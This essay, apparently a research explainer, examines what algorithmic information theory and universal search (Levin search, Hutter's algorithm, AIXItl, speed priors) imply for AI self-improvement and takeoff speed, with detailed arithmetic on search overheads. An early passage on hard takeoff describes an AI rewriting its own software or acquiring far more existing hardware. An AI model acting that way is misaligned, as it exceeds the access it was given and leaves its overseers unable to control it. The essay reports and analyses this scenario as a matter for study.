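# What the theory of learning with limited computation implies for AI self-improvement and takeoff speed

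## The question and the concepts it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves itself or its successors, and the improved systems do the next round of improving. The best-known argument that this process could run away comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

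Chalmers (2010) spells out the repeating step in *The Singularity*. If people build a machine more intelligent than any human, it will be better than people at designing machines. It can then design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design, and therefore more intelligent than itself, since people designed it. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows.

This yields a rising sequence, but it doesn't give the size or dates of the steps. If each generation adds half as much as the one before, the sequence keeps rising, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain. According to *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the technology think tank IEET, Good's notion had more to do with how the explosion begins than with its extent or the speed of its later phases.

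Takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI capability rises once AI does much of the work of improving AI, therefore needs its own argument, and estimates vary widely. For the step from somewhat above human level to far above it, Chalmers took "within decades" as the cautious figure, thought "within years" was not unreasonable, and noted that some people would say days. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the fast end of the range, often called a hard takeoff, in which an AI rewrites its own software or acquires far more of the existing hardware, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. Some forecasts also rely on bootstrapping, in which a weak starting system reaches high capability mainly through its own search and learning.

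Most research now published as self-improvement is more modest. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves as measured by a fixed external test such as a proof checker. They reserve the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Their definition is narrower than the one above, which includes an AI that helps to design its successors even if people still decide what "better" means.

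### Two questions

How far could a weak early system get by searching for better programs? An AI is a program, and a better AI is another program. A file of only 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of plain text, can take $2^{1000}$ forms, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Almost none of them do anything useful, so a system with no idea where to look would struggle to find a better program.

Does the difficulty of further improvement grow faster than the improver's ability? This question applies equally to strong and weak systems. Yudkowsky calls it the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and names three broad positions: a fizzle, in which the gains die out; a combustion, in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy; and an explosion.

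He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that whether a process sustains itself is a separate question from how long each round takes. Yudkowsky does not use it to argue that minds behave like uranium.

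The two questions can have different answers. Search from a weak start could be hopeless, while an AI that people built by ordinary research quickly improves its successors. Or the early gains could come easily and then stop. One argument that self-improvement will stall is that most interesting tasks require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. Even stating that claim properly requires some complexity theory.

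### Speed and intelligence

A more capable system may do the same thinking faster, or it may think better. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) makes this distinction central, defining a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources and an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond human level.

Chalmers traces the argument for a speed explosion to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory described below. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and that AIs of human ability take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … sums to four years, by which time speed would in theory have passed every finite level. Chalmers notes that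 physical limits would end the process earlier. The argument also makes the researchers faster without making them any cleverer. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relays an objection of this kind from Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however much you speed up its thinking.

Hutter uses games to show when speed matters. In a world that contains only tic-tac-toe, perfect play is easy to learn, and after that extra speed doesn't improve play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but no feasible computer can carry it out. A chess program can therefore keep using extra speed to find better moves. Hutter accepts that this makes the boundary between speed and intelligence hard to draw.

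Whether growth looks explosive also depends on how performance is measured. If perfect chess scores 1 and a program's score climbs steadily towards it, the score never exceeds 1. But if the score is 1 divided by the program's remaining distance from perfection, the same program playing the same games has a score that grows to infinity. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, but every forecast of "explosive" growth assumes some choice of scale.

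He also considers a simulated society of AIs running on a fixed amount of computing power, and writes that an intelligence explosion there "seems implausible", even with better algorithms. This is a judgement he gives without proof, and it depends on how much algorithms can improve on the same machine.

### Programs as strings of bits

The theorems treat a program as a finite string of 0s and 1s. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable translator program. An ordinary laptop would be one if it had unlimited memory. Once we fix a universal machine, looking for a better program means searching a list that starts 0, 1, 00, 01 and contains every program.

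The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million bits that alternate 0101 and so on have low complexity, because a very short program can print "01" half a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs to go around. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than $n$ bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

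Choosing a different universal machine changes the complexity of a string by at most a constant, the length of the translator between the two machines. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can account for most of the complexity of a short one.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program might be a few thousand bits long, but by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so the first program cannot exist.

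The definition does not depend on running time. The first trillion digits of pi have low complexity because a short program prints them, however long it takes.

### Solomonoff induction and why no computer can run it

Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on the same foundation. Solomonoff induction considers every program consistent with the data so far and gives a program of $L$ bits weight $2^{-L}$, so shorter programs get more weight. Suppose the data are 01010101. A 20-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 30-bit program prints 01010101 and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight, so between these two the odds that the next symbol is 0 are 1,024 to 1. If the next symbol is 1, the shorter program is ruled out.

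A learner of this kind needs very little data. Suppose the true source is a program of $L$ bits, and the learner always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight belonged to programs that the new symbol rules out. The total weight starts at no more than 1, because the theory codes programs so that none is the beginning of another. After $m$ mistakes, at most $2^{-m}$ is left. The true program is never ruled out and keeps its weight of $2^{-L}$, so $m$ cannot exceed $L$. For example, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes on a 20-bit regularity, however strange the regularity looks.

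But no computer can do this. To weigh the programs consistent with the data, a machine has to determine which programs ever produce the data, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will finish or run forever. A program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps may print the right symbol on the next one. Running the programs for longer improves the approximation, but there is no way to tell when it is good enough.

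Hutter's theory of intelligence has the same limitation. He and Shane Legg measure an agent by its expected performance across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. An agent called AIXI has the highest possible score but is uncomputable. Real agents can approach it but not reach it. How far humans are below this bound is unknown. Hutter doubts that they are already close to it but says he cannot rule it out.

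### Running time, hard cases and large numbers

When computing is limited, it matters how running time grows with the size of the input, written $n$. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two examples. Finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of $n$ integers takes about $n^2$ steps. Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of $n$ points takes about $n^3$. Both times are polynomial, meaning that $n$ is raised to a fixed power. At a billion steps a second, finding the routes in a network of a thousand points takes about a second.

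An exponential running time has $n$ in the exponent. The standard example is 3-SAT, where the input is a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables. Each condition offers three alternatives, and the task is to find out whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying every setting takes up to $2^n$ attempts. For 100 variables, at a billion attempts a second, this would take about 40 trillion years. A computer twice as fast could handle 101 variables in the same time.

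These figures describe the worst case, the hardest input of each size. The average case, which concerns typical inputs, can be much easier. Finding a factor of a randomly chosen whole number is often trivial, because half of all whole numbers are even, but the product of two large primes of similar size can be too hard to factor with any method in use. Similarly, engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of variables, because their formulas have structure that a good solver can exploit.

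Most results in this field are also asymptotic, meaning they describe growth as $n$ gets large and leave out constant factors. A method that takes $1{,}000{,}000\,n$ steps is asymptotically faster than one that takes $n^2$, but it is slower whenever $n$ is below a million.

An extreme case came in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c$ above zero. As Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), this is a claim about the worst case. The core algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) came from a Claude model working without human input; the notation $o(n)$ means an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026)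 that the exponent in OpenAI's version is of order $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which eventually falls below any fixed positive multiple of $n$.

Szeider calculates from OpenAI's parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that even the better version of its algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so any speedup begins only beyond that size. For comparison, the observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, the method that working solvers already use, in practice.

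### Why a theorem might bear on a forecast

A takeoff forecast is a claim about what some program will achieve with certain resources, and mathematics can sometimes rule such claims out. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can do a task with less than a stated amount of time or data. It applies to every algorithm of that kind, including any that a future AI might invent.

Some limits concern the information a program can hold. A thousand-bit program that receives no input cannot print a string whose Kolmogorov complexity is a million bits, however long it runs, because the program would be a short description of that string. Other limits concern the amount of data a learner has. Twenty yes-or-no observations can separate at most $2^{20}$ hypotheses, about a million, so a learner facing a billion hypotheses needs at least thirty observations to be sure which one is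 right.

Many lower bounds on running time are conditional on conjectures that researchers believe largely because long efforts to refute them have failed. Computational Complexity states that such failure "is not mathematical evidence". If a conjecture is refuted, the bounds that depend on it become unproven, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

The conditions of a theorem matter as much as its conclusion. Suppose a system must find a secret string of 100 random bits, and a checker answers each attempt with only "right" or "wrong". No strategy, however intelligent, does better than about $2^{99}$ attempts on average. If the checker instead reports how many bits are correct, about a hundred attempts are enough, because the system can flip one bit at a time and see whether the count goes up or down. Levin search is a general method for the setting where the checker answers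 only "right" or "wrong". It runs all programs in parallel, giving shorter ones more time, until one passes the check.

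## Levin search and the cost of finding programs blindly

The mathematician Leonid Levin announced the idea in 1973, in a two-page paper called *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. Most of the paper is about problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find, such as finding a proof of limited length. Near the end, Levin states in one sentence, without proof, a theorem that every problem of this kind has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, up to a constant factor and an added term that grows polynomially with the length of the input. He didn't describe the algorithm, but according to *The New AI*, an overview of universal problem solvers, it may have been the one now named after him.

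### The algorithm, phase by phase

Levin search works in phases. In phase $i$, the computer runs every program $p$ whose length $|p|$ is at most $i$ bits, each from the start for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, and checks any output. If an output passes, the search ends. Otherwise phase $i+1$ begins.

In phase 3, for example, the two one-bit programs get 4 steps each, the four two-bit programs get 2 steps each, and the eight three-bit programs get 1 step each. That makes 8 steps for each length and 24 in all. In phase 4, all of these programs get twice as many steps, and the sixteen four-bit programs get 1 step each. A program that would run forever can't stall the search, because it uses only its own allotment.

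Suppose some program $p$ solves the problem in $t$ steps, including the time to check its answer. It finishes in the first phase $i$ that allots it at least $t$ steps, so that $2^{i-|p|} \ge t$, or equivalently $|p| + \log_2 t \le i$. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, just under $2^{10}$, finishes in phase 30.

If no program is the beginning of another, as in Solomonoff's theory, the fractions $2^{-|p|}$ add up to at most 1, so phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps. This limit doubles with each phase, so the phases up to and including phase $i$ take fewer than $2^{i+1}$ steps in total. In the example, the search takes at most about 2 billion steps to find a program that runs for 1,000 steps.

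In general, $p$ uses more than half of its allotment in the phase where it finishes, since otherwise it would have finished one phase earlier. The whole search therefore takes less than $4 \cdot 2^{|p|} \cdot t$ steps. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the same derivation, which he credits to Solomonoff, for a program that uses its allotment exactly, in which case the 4 becomes a 2.

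The search overhead, the factor by which a general search is slower than the best program for the task, is therefore about $2^{|p|}$. It depends on the program and not on the input, so it is the same for the largest problem $p$ can solve as for the smallest. The search also doesn't require anyone to know $p$ in advance. Levin search is optimal by the usual standard in complexity theory, which ignores constant factors.

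### Kt complexity

The program that ends the search need not be the fastest one. A 50-bit program that takes a million steps finishes in phase 70, long before a 100-bit program that takes a thousand steps, which would finish in phase 110. What counts is length plus the logarithm of running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write the smallest such value for a string $x$ as

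$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\},$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that output $x$ and $t(p,x)$ is the time $p$ takes to do so. This is the Kt complexity of $x$. Rounded up, it is the number of the phase in which the search first prints $x$.

In Kt complexity, one more bit of program length counts as much as a doubling of running time, so length usually dominates. If a 1,000-bit program prints the first trillion digits of pi in $10^{15}$ steps, the digits' Kt complexity is at most about 1,050. If the program took $10^{30}$ steps, that bound would rise only to about 1,100.

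Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt complexity is computable. Every string $x$ has a program that contains and prints it, so running the phases in order will eventually print $x$, and no program from a later phase can have a lower value. Computing Kt can take time exponential in its value. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes Kt as the logarithm of the running time of universal search, excluding the time spent checking.

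In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, Levin (1984) used Kt to describe his method in another way. A computer can try candidate solutions to a problem in order of their Kt complexity relative to the problem statement, instead of in order of length. Levin states that this is the fastest way to solve any search problem, within a constant factor.

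### The need for a quick check

Most programs that halt print something useless, so the search depends on a check that is both reliable and fast. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give examples where such a check exists: code that must pass unit tests, a theorem with a proof checker, and a protein shape that should minimise an energy function. They point out that a solver in these settings can reach perfect accuracy without learning anything, by trying every candidate until one passes, so learning only saves time.

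Other tasks have no such check. If a 3-SAT formula has no solution, Levin search runs forever, because no output can pass. When results are partly random, one successful run doesn't establish that a program is good, so *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) redefines the search. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a more extreme case, in which a machine has to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Fully testing one program would take that whole lifetime, so the machine could test only one.

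Checking candidates also takes a lot of computation when the search is for a better AI. Each candidate has to be run on a range of tasks, and often has to be trained first. The running time $t$ includes this work. If one evaluation takes $10^{15}$ steps, which is about $2^{50}$, a search that reaches phase 92 can evaluate no program longer than 42 bits.

### What $10^{30}$ steps buy

Filan and colleagues count every string of bits as a program, including strings that begin with another program. Each length from 1 to $i$ then costs $2^i$ steps, and phase $i$ costs $i \cdot 2^i$. The first $k$ phases together cost

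$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,2^i = 2^{k+1}(k-1) + 2$$

steps. For $k = 92$ this is about $9 \times 10^{29}$, and for $k = 93$ it is about $1.8 \times 10^{30}$. A computer with $10^{30}$ steps to spend therefore completes 92 phases. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take about 32,000 years.

| Steps available | Phases completed | Longest program that gets a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 53 | 33 bits |
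| $10^{24}$ | 72 | 52 bits |
| $10^{30}$ | 92 | 72 bits |
| $10^{33}$ | 101 | 81 bits |

Increasing the computation a thousandfold, from $10^{30}$ to $10^{33}$ steps, completes only nine more phases. Nine characters of plain text take up 72 bits. A 100-byte program, roughly a line or two of code, has 800 bits, so it first runs in phase 800, which takes about $10^{244}$ steps to complete.

Using the coding from the derivation above, in which no program is the beginning of another, changes little. With $10^{30}$ steps, the search completes at least 98 phases instead of 92, but the programs are somewhat longer because each has to mark its own end.

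### Hutter's algorithm for all well-defined problems

Levin search has two obvious weaknesses, the factor $2^{|p|}$ and the need to check answers. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) shows how to remove both when the problem has an exact formal definition. Hutter's algorithm starts from either a program $p^*$ that solves the problem correctly, however slowly, or a formal specification of the right answer. Given an input $x$, it runs three processes in parallel.

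The first process gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all proofs in some formal system, shortest first. It picks out proofs that a program $p$ gives the same output as $p^*$ on every input, and that a second program, $t_p$, computes an upper bound on the running time of $p$. It adds each such pair $(p, t_p)$ to a list.

The second process, which also gets 10%, computes the time limits of the listed programs for the input $x$ and keeps track of the lowest. It divides its time as Levin search does, so a pair gets less time the longer its two programs are.

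The third process gets the remaining 80% of the computing time and runs the program with the lowest time limit found so far. It runs the program for 1 step, then 2, then 4, then 8, restarting each time, and switches programs when the second process finds one with a lower limit. When a program halts, its output is the answer, which needs no checking because every program on the list has been proved correct.

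The time limits are what gets rid of the factor $2^{|p|}$. Without them, the third process would have no way to tell which of the correct programs is fastest on $x$, and would have to share its time among all of them. Hutter proves that for every listed program $p$ the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot time_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $time_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to compute the limit $t_p(x)$, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on $x$.

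The factor of 5 comes from the restarts. If the best program has a limit of $t$ steps, the final run may last up to $2t$ steps, and all the earlier runs together add less than another $2t$. The total is at most $4t$ steps, which take as long as $5t$ because the third process gets only 80% of the computing time. Giving it a larger share lowers the factor towards 4 but increases the other constants.

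Those constants are already very large. Hutter gives them as

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(proof)+1} \cdot O\big(l(proof)^2\big),$$

where $l$ stands for length in bits. The second one is the cost of going through all shorter proofs and checking each of them. Suppose that the proof is 10,000 bits long, or 1,250 characters, which is short for a fully formal proof about a program. Then $c_p$ is around $10^{3020}$, if we take the factor hidden in the $O$ notation to be 1. With an 800-bit program and a 200-bit time limit, $d_p$ is about $4 \times 10^{302}$. Hutter himself calls his bounds on these constants "tremendous" and offers the paper as a warning about what the $O$ notation can hide.

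This problem is slightly less severe for two reasons. First, the proofs don't depend on the input, so a computer that solves many instances of the same problem incurs $c_p$ only once. Second, many algorithms have a time limit that is very easy to compute, such as a formula in $n$, so the term with $d_p$ grows little. But if no such limit exists, the only one available may be the program's own running time. The guaranteed slowdown is then a factor of $5 + d_p$, which brings back the exponential overhead.

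Hutter's example is the multiplication of two $n \times n$ matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and in 2002 nobody knew whether a method with $n^2 \log n$ steps was possible. If such a method existed and had a proof, Hutter's algorithm would match it within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preprint in November 2026 which argues that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, and that only part of the proof is machine-checked. If the proof holds, a method with $n^2 \log n$ steps is impossible. A method that reaches the exponent 9/4 had come out a month before the preprint, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit version.

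Hutter's algorithm has therefore had an asymptotic running time of about $n^{2.25}$ steps for matrix multiplication since 2002, because given enough time it would find the proof that the new method works. But no one could have learned the method by running the algorithm, because finding the proof would have taken too long.

Another consequence, which Hutter calls counter-intuitive, is that the fastest program for a problem is also among the shortest. The starting point $p^*$ can be the shortest program that provably solves the problem, however slow it is. Adding the three processes lengthens it by a fixed number of bits and gives the same guarantee as before. A longer program can therefore be faster by at most the constants in the formula.

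### Problems with no fastest program

Hutter's guarantee covers only programs that have a proof of correctness. He needs this restriction because of Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem, which shows that some computable problems have no fastest program, even if we ignore constant factors. For one such problem, given any program that solves it, there is another program that takes only the logarithm of the first one's running time on all but finitely many inputs. The faster program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end.

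Blum's proof constructs such a problem by going down the list of all programs and setting the answers so that any program that runs too fast gets at least one wrong. To compute the right answer for an input, a solver has to simulate the programs on the list and find out which ones the earlier answers have already ruled out. The programs near the top of the list take the longest to simulate. A solver can skip the first hundred if it contains a small table that records which of them ever get ruled out. A table for the first thousand makes it faster still, and a bigger table always helps, but no program can compute the correct tables for every size.

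There is therefore an endless series of ever faster programs, although no single program can generate the whole series. A self-improving system with such a task would never run out of possible speed-ups, but no fixed method would find them all. This doesn't conflict with Levin's theorem, which applies only where solutions are quick to check.

Blum's problems are artificial, and no one has shown that practical tasks behave like this. But the effect doesn't require astronomically hard problems. *On Optimal Inverters* proves Larry Stockmeyer's result that some problem solvable in exponential time has no optimal acceptor, meaning no best program for confirming yes answers.

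### An agent that cannot test its options

Hutter also used proofs for Schmidhuber's case of a machine with only one lifetime. His AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI, the ideal agent from the previous section. It considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps to choose each action.

As Schmidhuber describes it, AIXItl examines all proofs of up to $L$ bits before it acts, and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. Then, for each action, it runs all the programs it has kept, of which there may be about $2^l$, and takes the action proposed by the one that predicts the highest reward for itself. Hutter describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length.

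The preparation takes on the order of $L \cdot 2^L$ steps, and each action after that takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. If AIXItl chooses among programs of up to 100 bits that run for 1,000 steps, one action takes about $10^{33}$ steps. With programs of up to 800 bits, it takes about $10^{244}$. Unlike Levin search, which can stop early when a short program works, AIXItl needs this many steps for every action.

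### Could a small seed explode?

Levin search is simple and asymptotically optimal, but The New AI concedes that its constants may make it infeasible in practice. The paper is still somewhat enthusiastic about the method, and remarks with surprise that many books on search algorithms leave it out. An enthusiast might argue that because Levin search fits on a page and is an optimal problem solver, a small seed program built on it could set itself the problem of finding a better AI, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

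The argument overlooks the constants. Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown at far more than $10^{1000}$. The 3-SAT result of October 2026 shows how little practical use optimality up to such a constant can have. Since 1973, Levin search has matched OpenAI's algorithm, up to a constant factor, on every formula that has a solution, because one of the programs it runs is a version of that algorithm. Textbooks therefore contained an algorithm that was faster on those formulas than the exponential-time hypothesis allows for more than fifty years, but it didn't help anyone discover that the hypothesis was false. Similarly, P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the answer is yes, Levin search already finds those solutions in polynomial time.

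Hutter gives another example of how large a constant asymptotic analysis can ignore. A cruder search gives the first program on a list every second step, the second program every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. This slows down the $k$th program by a factor of about $2^k$, which looks much worse than Levin search. Yet the two are asymptotically equally good, because Levin search is itself a program on the list, and the cruder search runs it at a fixed but enormous slowdown.

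Faster hardware wouldn't make the search practical for the seed. If the seed has $10^{30}$ steps and the better program is 800 bits long, it needs about 710 doublings of computing power to complete phase 800. A program that deserved to be called a better AI would surely be much longer than 800 bits, unless it were another universal search with huge constants of its own.

Levin search also doesn't improve with practice. Its schedule is fixed, and failed phases give later ones no guidance beyond ruling out the programs that failed in the time they had. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an attempt to remove this restriction. It can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is useful.

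### Does the overhead rule out bootstrapping?

Blind search needs $2^{800}$ steps to find a 100-byte program, but this doesn't show that a weak system could never find a much better program. People write working programs of that length in minutes because they already know a great deal about what useful programs look like.

The factor $2^{|p|}$ arises because Levin search uses no prior knowledge and divides its time among programs by length alone. The derivation doesn't require this. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes the general version, where a program $p$ gets a share $P(p)$ of the time and the shares can reflect any expectation about which programs are promising. The search then takes about $1/P(p)$ times as long as the program itself. If the searcher's prior knowledge gives the right 800-bit program a share of one in a million, the search takes about a million times as long as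 running that program, and the program's length no longer matters. In the easiest case, where a programmer just doesn't know which of two known methods will be faster, running both side by side takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

Achille and Soatto turn this into a theorem about learning. The largest possible speed-up on a new task, measured as a logarithm, equals the algorithmic information shared by the task's solution and the system's training data. This is roughly the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. If a solution takes 800 bits to describe from scratch but only 40 bits for a system that has learned from the data, the factor falls from $2^{800}$ to $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. Chedid recalls a similar early proposal by Solomonoff to build new programs out of references to earlier solutions.

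Levin search has had some practical success under such conditions. Hutter cites work in which it solved rather difficult machine-learning problems, and he attributes that success to careful use.

Part of the sceptic's argument holds. If the starting system has no relevant knowledge and the checker returns only "right" or "wrong", the search does take exponential time, as it does for the secret string in the previous section. Bootstrapping from such a start is infeasible for programs much longer than those in the table above.

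For any other start, the difficulty of the search depends mainly on how many bits of the solution the system's knowledge fails to supply. A gap of 40 bits means about a trillion candidates, which is feasible if each one takes little compute to run and check. A gap of 140 bits means about $10^{42}$. The length of the finished program doesn't determine this gap, so the sceptic can't infer it from the size of a modern AI system. Narrowing the gap also takes computing time, because a learner has to extract the necessary knowledge from data.

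## Speed priors and the cost of predicting everything predictable

Solomonoff induction needs very little data to learn a regularity, but no computer can run it. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a replacement, the speed prior, that a computer can run, at least in principle. A speed prior gives more weight to data that short, fast programs produce.

Schmidhuber's objection to Solomonoff's weights, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, starts from a version of Levin search that runs all programs in phases and prints their output without checking it. After each phase, we can sum $2^{-|p|}$ over the programs $p$ that have printed the observed data so far. This sum rises towards Solomonoff's weight for those data, but no computable rule tells us which phase brings it close enough. Solomonoff's predictions therefore depend on phases beyond any limit we could compute in advance. He argued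 that data which take unlimited resources to produce should have probability zero.

Schmidhuber replaced Solomonoff's weights with the postulate that all the data that take more than $t$ steps to compute should together have a probability inversely proportional to $t$. This assumes more than Solomonoff did, because Schmidhuber supposed that a deterministic machine produces every bit, while Solomonoff required only that the source's probabilities be computable, which allows the source to be random. *The New AI* adds a practical motive. Existing computable substitutes for Solomonoff induction typically required the user to choose a class of models and a cost function, and Schmidhuber considered such choices ad hoc.

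### Two ways to weigh a program

Since each phase takes twice as long as the last, Schmidhuber gave it half the weight:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the inner sum runs over the programs whose output in phase $i$ starts with $x$.

We can sample from this prior by tossing a coin until it comes up heads and setting a budget of $2^i$ steps, where $i$ is the number of tosses. We then start a universal machine. Whenever it needs another bit of its program, we toss the coin to supply one and halve the budget. $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ is the probability that the output starts with $x$.

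Take a 20-bit program that needs about 1,000 steps. The coin produces the right 20 bits with probability $2^{-20}$. The budget must still be about $2^{10}$ after 20 halvings, so the first run of tosses has to last about 30 tosses, which has a probability of roughly $2^{-30}$. The program's weight is therefore around $2^{-50}$. Filan and colleagues prove the general version, that up to a constant factor

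$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The length of the program counts twice, once for guessing its bits and once for the halvings. In their own variant it counts once:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Each term is 2 to the power of $-(|p| + \log_2 t)$, and the sum in brackets is the quantity that Kt complexity minimises.

The difference can change which explanation gets more weight. Suppose two programs fit the data, one with 20 bits that takes $2^{30}$ steps and one with 30 bits that takes $2^{10}$ steps. Solomonoff's weights favour the shorter program by a factor of 1,024, and the variant favours the faster one by the same factor. Schmidhuber's prior gives them equal weight, because it puts more emphasis on brevity than the variant does.

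Under both priors, a program's weight also falls as the data grow, because $t$ is the time it takes to print all the data so far. If a program takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ symbols, its weight drops by a factor of four each time the data double. In the long run, programs much slower than the fastest one that fits the data contribute almost nothing.

### Few errors when the source is fast

As with Solomonoff induction, the data have a weight of at most $2^{-m}$ after $m$ errors. But the true program alone contributes $2^{-|p|}/t$ to the variant's weight. Therefore

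$$m \le |p| + \log_2 t,$$

and for Schmidhuber's prior $m \le 2|p| + \log_2 t$. If the program runs in polynomial time, $\log_2 t$ grows only as fast as $\log n$. These are the logarithmic error bounds that Filan and colleagues established in 2016, the first for any speed prior on data of this generality.

For a 20-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, the variant makes at most 60 errors in the first million symbols, and Schmidhuber's prior makes at most 80. Extending the data to a billion symbols raises each bound by only 20. Solomonoff induction would make at most 20 errors in total, however long the data.

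When the source is partly random, even a predictor that knows its exact probabilities makes errors, so we judge a learner by how many more it makes. Filan and colleagues prove that, for the variant, the expected extra loss over $n$ symbols is at most of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$ if the source's probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time. The average extra loss per symbol therefore shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

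Their proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior. A program that prints random data has to contain the random bits, and because program length counts twice, the guaranteed weight is roughly the square of the data's true probability. For a series of fair coin tosses, the bound grows as fast as the data, so it guarantees nothing. They suspect that the prior lacks the stronger property, but they left the question open. A prior that assumes a deterministic source may be a poor fit for random ones.

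### The time it takes to compute the weights

Sampling from a speed prior is easy, but prediction requires the weight the prior gives to the particular data seen so far, and the coin-tossing procedure would almost never print those data. The direct way to compute the weight is to run the phases in order and stop once the remaining ones can no longer change it enough to matter.

For Schmidhuber's prior, all phases after the $k$th together contribute at most $2^{-k}$. Some program contains the $n$ bits of data and prints them, which guarantees the data a weight of about $2^{-2n}$, so slightly more than $2n$ phases are enough to approximate its weight. This takes time exponential in $n$. For 100 bits of data, 200 phases take more than $10^{62}$ steps.

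The variant takes far more computation, because long programs keep more of the weight. There could be $2^{k+1}$ relevant programs of $k+1$ bits that each take only $k+1$ steps, the time needed to read them, and together they would weigh $1/(k+1)$. The bound on the remaining weight therefore shrinks like $1/k$ instead of $2^{-k}$, so the number of phases is exponential in $n$ and the running time is doubly exponential. A typical string of 10 bits needs more than 2,000 phases, or over $10^{600}$ steps.

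These figures are for one method, and a cleverer one might be much faster. But Filan and colleagues prove that no method can approximate either prior in polynomial time on all data.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

The proof assumes that a fast approximation exists and uses it to build a sequence. At each step, a program computes the approximate weights of the two possible continuations, 0 and 1, and appends the one with less weight, or 1 if they tie. The predictor guesses the one with more weight, or 0 if they tie, so it is wrong at every step.

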